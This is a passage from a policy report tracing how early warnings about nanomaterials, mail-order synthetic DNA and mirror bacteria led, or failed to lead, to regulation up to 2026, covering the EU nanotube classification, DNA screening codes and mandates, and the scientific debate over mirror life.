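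Scientists had observed the voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA almost perfectly, but they could see what rival laboratories published. A company could ignore the voluntary reporting schemes for nanomaterials without anyone noticing, which spared it a lot of paperwork and kept its recipes secret. France and Belgium instead made reporting compulsory for anyone handling more than 100 grams a year.

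Existing laws were little help. American chemical law identified substances by their molecular structure, so tiny particles of silver counted as ordinary silver. Hansen and colleagues also describe how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk before it could demand the tests that would reveal one. Congress loosened this requirement in 2016, and in 2017 the EPA ordered companies to report once on the nanomaterials they made. In Europe, some companies registered nanotubes as a new substance while others treated them as graphite.

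### European rules

The first European law aimed at nanomaterials in consumer goods covered cosmetics. The EU adopted it in 2009, and since July 2013 cosmetics that contain nanomaterials have had to show the word "nano" in brackets after the ingredient. The law also obliges companies to notify the European Commission when their products contain nanomaterials, and the Commission can ask scientists to assess the material. This is more useful than the label, which doesn't tell shoppers whether the ingredient is harmful. In 2024 the EU used this process to ban about a dozen nanomaterials from cosmetics, including forms of copper, gold and platinum.

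Most other uses fall under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, which is based on the principle of "no data, no market". When it took effect in 2007, it did not specify whether a nanomaterial was a separate substance from the ordinary form of the same material. Since January 2020, companies have had to describe each nanoform they sell and supply safety data for it.

Early compliance was poor. Based on the French and Belgian registers and a catalogue of cosmetics, the European Chemicals Agency had expected companies to update their registrations for about 300 substances. By late February it had received updates for 36, and half of the files failed a basic completeness check, according to a notice republished by Chemycal (2020). Some companies may just have been late, but five years later the German authorities found that many files still lacked the required data, according to the Federal Environment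 Ministry's *REACH requirements for nanomaterials in need of revision* (2025). Companies often had not properly identified their nanoforms, and standard test methods suited to such materials were missing.

This is partly a result of acting early. The 2004 report was right that nanomaterials needed separate tests, but regulators can't enforce a test that nobody has standardised. According to the German finding, companies had not said exactly what they were selling, which is harder to excuse.

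### The latest on nanotubes

European regulators have taken their strongest action on the fibres that most resemble asbestos. National Law Review's *ECHA Begins Consultation on CLH Proposal for Multi-Walled Carbon Tubes* (2021) reports that Germany proposed classifying them as a cause of cancer and that public consultation opened in July 2021. The European Chemicals Agency's risk committee agreed with the proposal. The Commission published the decision in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 May 2026, according to the Nanotechnology Industries Association.

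The classification is category 1B, for substances that regulators presume, from animal evidence, to cause cancer in people. It covers multi-walled carbon nanotubes at least 30 nanometres wide and at least 5 micrometres long. EU law requires employers to replace a category 1B substance where they can and otherwise to keep workers' exposure as low as possible. These duties should matter more than any label. As of January 2026 the EU still had no binding exposure limit specifically for any manufactured nanomaterial.

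A further restriction would stop companies from selling these nanotubes to the general public and require a label reserving them for professionals. The European Commission's *Draft Commission Regulation amending Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament* (2026) was open for comment until 20 March, and the Commission planned to adopt it early in the year, according to CDX's *EU Proposes New Restrictions on CMR Substances Under REACH*. It applies to the material and to mixtures, but not to finished objects such as a racket with nanotubes in its frame. The restriction would change little in practice, since hardly anyone buys nanotube powder for the home.

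The industry association accepts the classification. It asked for the restriction to cover only fibres 5 to 100 micrometres long, because it thinks those are the ones people could breathe in deeply (NIA proposal).

The 30-nanometre boundary is a bigger problem because many of the nanotubes that manufacturers buy in bulk for plastics and batteries are only 10 to 15 nanometres wide, so the classification doesn't cover them. Nanotubes of this thin, flexible kind caused lung cancer in some of the rat studies. Because the rule is based on the comparison with asbestos, it covers the fibres most like asbestos and could push companies towards a type that scientists haven't shown to be safe.

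American regulators handle nanomaterials product by product. On 24 July 2026 the EPA published a rule on new uses of one particular multi-walled carbon nanotube (Nanotechnology Now's *EPA Issues Final SNUR for Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes (P-22-163)*). In Massachusetts, two campaign groups petitioned the state in June 2020 to put nanotubes on its list of toxic substances. Nearly five years later the state's advisers supported the listing but were still at the draft stage. TURI's *Carbon Nanotube and Fiber Policy Analysis* (2025) could identify only eight companies in the covered industries that probably used nanotubes or similar fibres, and 36 that possibly did. It recommended a reporting threshold of one pound a year, because most users, if not all, would fall below the usual 1,000 pounds for the most hazardous substances.

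### How far each warning got

Drexler's warning reached politicians and produced a study, but went no further. By this report's definitions it was an ignored warning, although governments had good reason not to regulate machines that nobody knew how to build. It still affected the debate by helping to bring about the British inquiry and by raising a fear that scientists distanced themselves from.

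Drexler thinks the warning affected the technology too. In a 2004 article he argued that the leaders of the US programme, worried that public fear would endanger their funding, defined nanotechnology to exclude the machines he had proposed. If he is right, the warning held back the research it was about. But many chemists doubted the machines would work, so research on them might well have gone unfunded anyway.

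The warning about particles and nanotubes had much more effect. It has led to a large body of research and to binding rules, though companies have complied only partly. The cosmetics bans have changed products, and the exposures measured at American companies suggest that some employers are careful. There's no sign that the warning slowed the technology. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that the world made more than 14,400 tonnes of nanotubes in 2022. So far the warning seems to have mostly changed procedures, and it will be decades before anyone can tell whether it has reduced harm.

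The foresight programmes deserve only part of the credit. Scientists who already knew about fibres made the asbestos comparison before any of the programmes existed. Toxicologists with a background in asbestos research ran the Edinburgh mouse study, which did much to make people take the comparison seriously. Part of their funding came from the Colt Foundation, a charity for research on occupational disease. The study would almost certainly have happened without the Arizona centre or the citizens' forum. The 2004 report probably mattered more, because it gave regulators recommendations several years before the cancer studies. Regulators followed some of them, but the materials had been on sale for well over a decade by the time the European data rules arrived.

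## Synthetic biology: two decades from proposal to required screening

Regulators of nanomaterials often did not know who was making what, but companies that make DNA to order know what they are making and for whom, because every customer has to send them a sequence and a delivery address. People who worried about synthetic DNA could therefore propose a specific safeguard early on, called screening, in which the supplier checks what the sequence is and who ordered it before shipping.

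### Ordering DNA by mail

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical units called nucleotides, and their order carries an organism's genetic instructions. Scientists can order a gene by entering its sequence on a supplier's website. The company assembles the DNA, checks it, copies it inside bacteria and sends it by express mail. In 2010 about 50 companies made gene-length DNA, mainly in the United States, Germany and China, according to *Double-Edged DNA* in Issues in Science and Technology. Their customers use it to study cells and to develop vaccines and medicines.

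The worry is that somebody could order the genes of a dangerous virus. In 2002 Eckard Wimmer and colleagues at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from live virus. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, note that this should not have surprised virologists. David Baltimore, who had helped organise the Asilomar meeting, had shown with a student in 1981 that cells could produce poliovirus from a DNA copy of its genes. But policymakers took notice in 2002 because the starting materials were now published data and commercial products. Wimmer told the *New York Times* that his work was a warning that terrorists could make such weapons "without needing the real thing".

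In June 2004 the Harvard geneticist George Church turned the worry into a plan. He proposed that:

- suppliers compare every order with the pathogens and toxins that US law already restricts
- the government license the machines and chemicals for making DNA
- a central clearinghouse investigate matches, look for related orders at other companies and alert the police
- researchers with approval to work on restricted organisms be exempt

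Church also described how to test the system and who would pay for it. According to a news report that McCullagh (2004) reposted in *Will synthetic biology spawn biohackers?*, he thought the danger was comparable to that of nuclear weapons, and that engineering a pathogen was much easier than building a fusion bomb. Sceptics have since replied that a published sequence is not enough to build a working organism, because doing so takes practical skills that people can learn only in a laboratory.

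Before Church's proposal, Blue Heron Biotechnology, a company near Seattle, already checked its customers, and it started checking sequences as well after the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001. Church called for everybody to screen, with a central body to connect one company's suspicions with another's.

Congress moved quickly but more narrowly. In December 2004 it made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime, punishable by 25 years to life in prison. Legislators defined the virus as anything with more than 85% of its genetic sequence, which arguably included the harmless virus in the smallpox vaccine. DNA companies feared that filling an ordinary order could make them accomplices to a crime. Two years later, an official advisory board recommended repealing the law.

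### The 2006 dispute over self-governance

Synthetic biology is the attempt to design and build living things, or parts of them, as engineers build machines. In May 2006 its practitioners met in Berkeley, California, to consider a voluntary code that the Berkeley lawyer Stephen Maurer had drafted. Some proposed that DNA companies screen orders and report suspicious ones to the police.

Two days before the meeting, 38 organisations, including environmental, trade union and arms-control groups, published an open letter telling the scientists to withdraw the plan. *Policing ourselves* (2006), an editorial in *Nature*, counted 35. The objections were mostly about who was making the rules. Sue Mayer of the campaign group GeneWatch UK said that scientists creating new life forms could not act as "judge and jury", according to ETC Group's *Global Coalition Sounds the Alarm on Synthetic Biology*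 (2006).

The signatories based much of their argument on recombinant DNA. They believed the Asilomar meeting of 1975 had pre-empted public debate, delayed proper regulation and left out questions of ownership and economic power. They wanted mandatory rules under the precautionary principle, and they thought voluntary ones would do little to prevent misuse (full text in GMWatch, *Global Coalition Sounds the Alarm on Synthetic Biology*, 2006).

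This is only partly fair to Asilomar, which did lead to rules from the main research funder. The Berkeley plan contained nothing comparable.

The scientists pledged to develop better tools for spotting dangerous orders but decided against adopting the code, according to a *New Scientist* report quoted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Stephen M. Maurer, J.D*. A year later ETC Group (2007) wrote that the plans had been "quietly dropped" after the letter, and complained that the scientists had not started the wider public dialogue it had asked for. The campaigners had helped to stop the code, which was weak, but had not secured a stronger rule in its place.

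### The industry code of 2009

In June 2006, a few weeks after the Berkeley meeting, a *Guardian* reporter bought a tiny, harmless piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London, showing how little control there was over DNA orders. That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium to agree on common safety practices, and by October 2007 they had arranged to report suspicious orders to the FBI. But the consortium relied on volunteers and gradually stopped working.

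Five German companies then began writing a code of conduct through public workshops and drafts open to comment. It called for a human expert to examine any order that resembled a dangerous sequence. In 2009 the two largest suppliers, DNA2.0 in California and GeneArt in Germany, proposed replacing the experts with an automatic comparison against a fixed list, which would be faster and cheaper. Other companies objected that this was worse than what many of them already did, and by September the two had backed down.

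The German group finished its code on 3 November 2009. Sixteen days later DNA2.0, GeneArt, Blue Heron and two others announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and a protocol of their own. Its members promised to:

- compare every gene order with large public databases of sequences
- have an expert review any match with a known pathogen or toxin
- verify the customer, with extra checks for dangerous sequences
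- refuse suspicious orders and report them
- keep records for eight years

The two codes were almost identical and, according to Issues in Science and Technology, differed mainly in who had written them. Any company could help draft the German code, while the largest suppliers had written theirs in secret, and small companies feared they would have no say in future changes. In some ways, it looked as if the large companies were using a warning about risk for their own benefit, but they ended up with the stricter kind of screening, which cost them more.

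### How many companies screened, and why they paid

The five founders of the IGSC had more than 80% of the world market for synthetic genes in 2009. A 2015 study from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, found that American suppliers widely followed the government's voluntary guidance. But *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have a publicly identifiable way of screening. The two figures are compatible because the 80% is a share of sales and the small fraction is a share of companies. Some of the 700 may also screen without saying so publicly. Tests of companies that screened voluntarily found patchy results.

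For safety, the share of companies that screen orders matters more than their share of sales, because a buyer refused by nine large suppliers can still get the order from a small one.

The firms that screened had several reasons. A disaster with one company's DNA would damage them all, and the company that sold it might be liable. The firms also hoped to have sound rules before anything went wrong, so that legislators would not pass another law like the one on smallpox. Some managers thought screening was right. Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, admits in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is costly, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue.

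A hypothetical example shows why the large companies would volunteer to screen first. Suppose that each dollar a company spends on screening saves the whole industry $5 in expected losses, and that companies share those losses in proportion to their sales. A company with 30% of the market would save $1.50 for each dollar it spends, while a company with 2% would save only 10 cents.

Competition makes this worse. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026) describes how suppliers who skip the checks can offer lower prices and faster delivery. The price of DNA has also fallen steeply while the cost of expert reviewers has not, so screening takes up a growing share of what a company spends on each order.

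Some companies asked the government to regulate them. Gammack wants a national law with audits and real penalties, because suppliers that skip screening may win orders from those that do it. He has an interest in such a law, since his company already pays for screening and a law would make its competitors pay too. DuPont had a similar reason to favour the ozone treaty.

### From voluntary guidance to a funding condition

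In December 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on the misuse of biology, recommended that the government require suppliers to screen orders. It also recommended common screening standards and a requirement that federally funded researchers buy from suppliers that met them.

The government set up a working group in 2007, which chose voluntary guidance over binding rules. Officials worried that binding rules would slow research and put American suppliers at a disadvantage abroad. They also thought the technology was changing too fast for law. This is close to the Collingridge dilemma, except that officials already understood the risk but lacked an agreed way to define a dangerous sequence. In 2010 a National Academies study found that nobody could yet predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease.

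The table shows the four versions of the US rules since then.

| Version | Who had to follow it | Who checked the suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance, October 2010 | Nobody; suppliers of double-stranded DNA could volunteer | Nobody |
| Guidance, October 2023 | Nobody; extended to RNA, shorter pieces, buyers, resellers and makers of DNA machines | Nobody |
| Framework, April 2024 | Researchers with federal life-science funding | Suppliers vouched for themselves |
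| National policy, November 2026 | Researchers with federal life-science funding | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |

The 2010 guidance asked companies to screen only for organisms that US law already controlled. Scientists at a public workshop on the draft complained that this was weaker than both industry codes, and one warned that a cheap official standard could lead the whole industry to lower its screening to match. The leading companies do not seem to have done so, since the IGSC kept its broader checks.

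Officials had promised to review the guidance regularly. They first tried to do so in 2018, the year Canadian scientists published a method for making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. The review lapsed, then restarted in 2020. The new guidance came out in October 2023, thirteen years after the first.

Work on screening sped up when AI became a political issue. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI included instructions on DNA screening because his advisers feared that AI would help people design or make dangerous organisms. The order led the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to issue its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). Starting on 26 April 2025, researchers with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that followed the framework.

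Nine days after that date, President Trump ordered his officials to revise or replace the framework and strengthen enforcement. He had already revoked Biden's AI order in January, before NIST had produced the technical standards that order called for. Officials missed the new order's deadlines of August 2025 for a replacement and November 2025 for a plan for buyers without federal money.

Epstein and colleagues found that researchers were confused about which rules still applied. Some assumed that the 2023 guidance was back in force, and others that it was no longer in force either. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department's page for scientists, said only that an update would follow when a new framework was available. So for 18 months, a reform that both presidents supported left researchers with less guidance than they had before it.

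### Pressure from Congress and an open letter

In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741). It would require every company that sells synthetic DNA or DNA-making machines in the United States to screen every order and customer. The Commerce Department would draw up the list of dangerous sequences. House members have also introduced a bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197.

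On 3 June 2026 two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, published an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory that session. The signatories included Nobel laureates, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to the foundation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

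GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) is more careful than many appeals of this kind. The signatories called the evidence on how far AI has raised the present danger "genuinely mixed", and said that the case for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI. Their second reason for keeping records was that investigators could trace an attack to its source even if the order had passed screening, and that knowing this might deter people from trying.

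### The national policy of 5 November 2026

The White House issued its replacement 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* summarises it. (The Nuclear Threat Initiative is a non-profit that has campaigned for screening.) The main requirements are:

- **Buyers.** Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another organisation, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory) only from certified suppliers.
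- **Suppliers.** To qualify, they must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a system that NIST has verified. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- **Machines.** A new benchtop synthesizer must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- **Penalties.** Violators can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

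The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days and reaches full force in October 2027.

Suppliers no longer vouch for their own screening, which is the biggest improvement over 2024. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, and test both suppliers and screening systems. This change may matter more than the penalties, because the main weakness of the voluntary system was that nobody could tell good screening from bad.

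### What the policy leaves out

Private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal money can still buy from any supplier, whether or not it screens orders. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) cites an estimate that about three-quarters of American life-science research has federal funding. Suppliers who serve customers with and without federal funding may decide to screen everybody, but those who sell only to customers without it have little reason to start. Someone planning an attack is much less likely than the average buyer to hold a federal grant, so the policy probably covers less than three-quarters of the risk.

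The policy applies only to new machines, and many laboratories already have older ones. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, cites Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University as saying that manufacturers are encouraged but not required to offer trade-ins or buy-backs. This is a case of lock-in, since it would have been far easier to build the safeguard into the machines before laboratories bought them. The Venter Institute, MIT and a Washington think tank had identified the machines' owners as a point for control in 2007.

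The third gap is money. NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy doubts that the agency will get what it needs to do so much work so quickly. An understaffed verification scheme could leave suppliers waiting for certificates, or go back to accepting their claims without checking them.

A future president can also change the policy as easily as the current one replaced the previous policy. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who has long campaigned for stricter screening, still welcomes the policy because it will make misuse harder. Gronvall also supports screening but calls it one tool among many. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural epidemics.

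### Rules in Europe and elsewhere

The European Commission proposed a stronger rule in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union would have to screen, whoever its customers are. Member states would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of their annual worldwide revenue. In October 2026, Mehta and Hopkins listed the proposal as still under consideration, with adoption expected in 2027.

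In October 2024 Britain published voluntary guidance for suppliers and users that closely resembles the American guidance of 2023. New Zealand has a bill that would make screening compulsory, but it has stalled over an unrelated dispute about genetically modified organisms. China has no national rule, though some of its largest suppliers, including BGI, have joined the IGSC.

American rules reach beyond American suppliers because foreign companies must follow them to sell to federally funded American researchers. Buyers in the United States account for about 30–40% of world purchases, and Mehta and Hopkins think domestic rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. That estimate fits a rule covering the whole US market, such as the Senate bill, better than a policy that applies only to federal grantees.

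### Did self-governance delay the law?

The campaigners of 2006 predicted that self-governance would postpone regulation, and much of the history supports them. The government's own advisers asked for mandatory screening in December 2006, when companies had only begun to organise. Officials then based their voluntary guidance on what the companies were doing. The companies had set up their first consortium partly to lobby for rules they could accept. When the 2015 study found that most American suppliers complied, it became harder to argue that a law was urgent.

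But the Berkeley scientists gave up their own code in 2006, and no law followed. Experts disagreed about how likely an attack was, and some still regard screening rules as largely for show. In Maryland, sponsors withdrew a state bill in 2021 after a technology industry group opposed it, arguing that the subject needed federal regulation. California passed a law in 2022, but it covers only purchasing by state universities. Members of Congress introduced bills in 2023, but none passed.

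The opposite argument is that the later rule depended on the voluntary system. The 2026 policy has the same basic parts as the IGSC protocol of 2009, including the requirement to keep records for eight years. By 2026 companies had shown that they could screen orders without ruining their business, and non-profits were offering free screening software. The industry was asking for a rule it might once have fought. A law written in 2006 could easily have resembled the smallpox law, with boundaries that made sense only to legislators.

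Self-governance probably gave officials both a workable design and a reason not to use it. They could have made the 2010 guidance a condition of research grants straight away, which is the best evidence that they waited too long. Most American buyers of synthetic genes depended on federal money, the largest suppliers already met the standard, and the advisory board had suggested such a condition. The 2015 study suggested it again. The rule would have been too narrow for later technology, but officials could have revised it, as the NIH did with its guidelines on recombinant DNA.

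The delay in requiring screening, from about 2010 to 2026, is hard to blame on early ignorance of the risks. Voluntary screening worked well enough to make the problem look solved, especially to people who measured its coverage by share of sales rather than by number of suppliers.

### Whether the feared harm has happened

No known attack has used a pathogen made from mail-order DNA. By 2010, Blue Heron's reviewers had examined many orders for pathogen genes and found no customer with malicious intent. Nearly all the orders were for vaccine development or basic research.

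This record is weak evidence about the danger, because rare events can go a long time without happening. If the chance of an attack had been 3% in every year since Church's proposal, the chance of seeing none in 22 years would be 0.97²², or about 51%. Even at 13% a year, the chance of seeing none would be almost 5%. The record is evidence against any prediction made in 2004 that attacks would soon be common.

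The absence of malicious customers at companies that screen is weak evidence that screening works. Criminals may have stayed away because of screening, because making a virus is difficult, or because very few people want to do it. They may also have gone to companies that don't screen.

The past may also be a poor guide to the next 22 years, since DNA is cheaper, the machines that make it are spreading and AI systems can now advise on laboratory work. These changes make screening more valuable and harder to do well. Writing for Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) call the November policy a big step in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They accept that screening might become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then put their effort elsewhere. As far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop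 synthesizers.

The targets for 2030 are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Checking whether suppliers meet these targets is a more practical way to judge the policy than waiting for an attack.

### How far the warning got

The warning drew attention within two years, and the largest companies made a commitment within about five. A binding rule with outside checks followed 17 years later. Compliance has barely begun, and the rule will not be fully in force until October 2027, more than 23 years after Church circulated his proposal.

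So far the warning has changed only procedures. The large suppliers check orders they might otherwise have filled unchecked, although Blue Heron would have checked its orders anyway. The technology has hardly changed, and the first difference will be machines that refuse unauthorised jobs. Whether the warning has reduced harm is unknown, and will remain unknown if screening succeeds completely.

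## Mirror bacteria: a warning about something not yet built

Companies had been selling synthetic DNA for years before anyone required them to screen orders, but nobody has yet made mirror bacteria. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria in 2024 included several who had once hoped to build them.

### What mirror life is

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. They contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but you can't turn one so that it matches the other. Chemists call this handedness chirality. Living things mostly use one form of each. Their proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA and RNA are made of right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule.

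In isolation, a mirror bacterium should work as well as an ordinary one, since its mirror parts would fit each other just as the originals do. People would have to build it, because evolution changes organisms bit by bit and could not reverse everything at once.

A mirror bacterium might grow in a body or in soil with little to stop it. Immune cells detect invaders with receptors that bind molecules of a particular shape, and a receptor that fits a molecule may not fit its mirror image. The viruses that kill bacteria, many of the microbes that eat them and most antibiotics depend on similar fits. Much of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium, but some nutrients are symmetrical, and Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) judged in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that there are enough of these for it to grow in many places.

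### The warning of 1992

After a team made the first mirror-image protein in 1992, chemists at Purdue University wrote in a letter to *Science* that mirror life "would have built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life" (quoted in Smith, 2025, *Opening remarks*). They advised anyone thinking of making it to consider the matter in detail first. *Wired* repeated the point in 2010.

Early recognition of the danger made no visible difference. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a leading candidate. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who was there, recalls that everybody thought the idea was cool and that no immunologists or infectious disease specialists were present (Ornes, 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). The foundation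 then gave $4 million to a group that planned to design and build mirror cells. Chinese, German and EU funders also paid for work on mirror biology.

The Purdue chemists had the main point right 27 years early. But in 1992 there was no research to stop, and by the time there was, the people planning it weren't thinking about a short letter from another field. A warning this far ahead of its technology probably needs someone to repeat it later.

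### How the builders changed their minds

Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who campaigns for stricter DNA screening, repeated it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, started funding his research on biological risks in 2019, the year of the Virginia meeting. In February 2022 he described his fears to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman took the problem to ecologists and immunologists he trusted, and none of them could reassure him.

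The group grew to include Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the 2019 grant. In late 2023 and early 2024 its members asked experts to refute the claim that mirror cells would be catastrophic. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was unworried at first because the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He then considered that the cells that first detect an invader use receptors that depend on handedness, so the body might never get as far as making antibodies.

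As with recombinant DNA, someone outside the research saw the danger before the researchers did. Adamala has said she is embarrassed that she didn't raise it herself.

Most of the signatories say they were sceptical at first, which is better evidence than the number of signatures. But it doesn't show how many of the experts they consulted remained unconvinced.

### The paper in *Science*

In December 2024, 38 scientists working in at least nine countries published their conclusions, alongside a technical report of 299 pages. They included two Nobel laureates, and George Church and Drew Endy, who also appear in the history of DNA screening. They judged that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans, and could spread like an invasive species with few predators. They presented this as plausible, not certain, and put the capability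 to build mirror life at least a decade away. They recommended that:

- nobody should do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and funders should say that they won't pay for it
- nobody should make a complete set of mirror genes, or of the mirror proteins a cell needs
- governments should consider monitoring sales of the building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA

They wanted no new restrictions on mirror molecules for medicine or research, and wanted most work on ordinary synthetic cells to continue.

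The 1975 Asilomar statement allowed most recombinant DNA experiments to proceed under containment. Adamala and colleagues rejected that option for mirror bacteria because laboratories have accidents and because anyone with a safely weakened mirror bacterium could make a version without the safeguards. Their reasoning matches Katja Grace's calculation about recombinant DNA, in which halving the rate of escapes hardly helps if the first escape is a disaster. Medicines wouldn't solve the problem either, because even if doctors could treat some patients, nobody could treat every forest and ocean.

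Estimates vary on how long it would take to create mirror bacteria. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports that it would take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. British experts at a January 2025 roundtable thought mirror organisms were at least decades away but couldn't rule out a breakthrough, according to the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025).

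### What organisations have done since

The warning reached international bodies within about a year. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) describes most of the responses in the table. The last two rows come from *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (WHO, 2026) and *Mirror Life* (UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board).

| Who | Response |
|---|---|
| Spirit of Asilomar summit, February 2025 | An appeal not to create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it wouldn't pose severe risks |
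| UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | A recommendation for a precautionary global moratorium |
| Several US funders, including Renaissance Philanthropy | A refusal to pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, or a condition that synthetic biology grants avoid enabling it |
| UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, October 2025 | Mirror biology added to its guidance on research open to misuse |
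| World Health Organization, February 2026 | A statement that mirror life has few foreseeable benefits and could cause catastrophic harm |
| UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board | A call for a global forum to define "red lines" |

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has also refused to fund research leading to a mirror microbe. Of the developments described here, only the funders' refusals directly change what a scientist can do. In February 2026 Ireland saw no sign of a formal moratorium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, was disappointed because he thought a promise not to work directly on creating mirror life was a simple thing to ask for.

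Mirror life has been the subject of many meetings. The Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester hosted discussions in 2025. Another, run by Arizona State University and the University of Nevada, Reno, drew more than 125 people, according to *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025). The US National Academies held a two-day workshop in September 2025 and published the proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Participants disagreed widely. One wanted clear technical milestones at which researchers would stop and review the evidence, while another thought it was too early to identify measures for reducing the risk. Organisers planned another meeting in Singapore for autumn 2026.

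These events are less independent than they look. The signatories set up a non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which requested the National Academies workshop and helped pay for the Arizona and Nevada meeting. Its funders include Coefficient Giving, which had funded Esvelt's original research, and Sloan. WHO's document relies heavily on the *Science* paper. These links don't make the warning wrong, but the long list of meetings doesn't mean that many groups reached the same conclusion independently.

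Governments have barely started to respond to the warning about mirror bacteria. In November 2026, the think tank RAND published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), an introduction for officials who "might encounter" the idea.

### Is the danger overstated?

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, makes the most detailed case that mirror life is remote. In *Mirror of the unknown* (2025), he says his group needed nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. A bacterium would need hundreds or thousands of different mirror components, correctly assembled, and nobody can yet build a working cell even from ordinary parts.

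Adamala replies that none of this depends on discoveries that might never come. She told Scientific American, for *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that she could list the things that need to happen. Also, the further away mirror bacteria are, the less anyone loses by giving up the goal of making them, so distance is a poor argument against doing so. Zhu agrees that a ban on making dangerous entities should be uncontroversial. He mostly objects to hard limits on basic research, which he thinks could deprive patients of useful drugs.

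The more important disagreement is about what a mirror bacterium would do. Some scientists point out that glycans, the sugar chains on the surface of cells, already exist in both left- and right-handed forms, and the immune system recognises both. The British roundtable noted that the mismatch between the bacterium's molecules and its host's might also hamper the bacterium, for instance by preventing it from invading cells. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas at Austin, isn't sure there is a threat, and places it at "about position 382" on his list of dangers to humanity.

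Adamala and colleagues argue that a mirror bacterium might not need any special ability to invade. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and people stay well because their immune systems clear them. The main question is therefore whether the immune system would also clear mirror bacteria, because if it didn't, their growth alone could kill.

The best evidence so far comes from mirror proteins, which resist the enzymes that normally cut up foreign proteins so the immune system can inspect them, and which don't reliably trigger antibodies. Drug developers like them for these reasons, and Zhu accepts that the same properties could make some mirror organisms harmful. But a single protein is a much simpler target than a whole bacterium covered in glycans.

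Researchers could narrow this gap without making anything dangerous, by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules. Fady's centre has listed such experiments. Its computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but it regards the evidence on immune evasion as less certain. Esvelt says that nobody has yet seriously tried to refute the hypothesis, but that is partly because nobody has done the experiments, so it is only weak evidence for his view.

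### Where the line runs

| Work | Current position |
|---|---|
| Mirror molecules for drugs, sensors or data storage | Widely accepted; WHO says they are not a focus of concern |
| Ordinary synthetic cells | The *Science* authors want most of this work to continue |
| A mirror ribosome | Disputed |
| A complete mirror genome or set of proteins | The *Science* authors want to prevent it |
| A mirror organism | Almost nobody now argues for making one |

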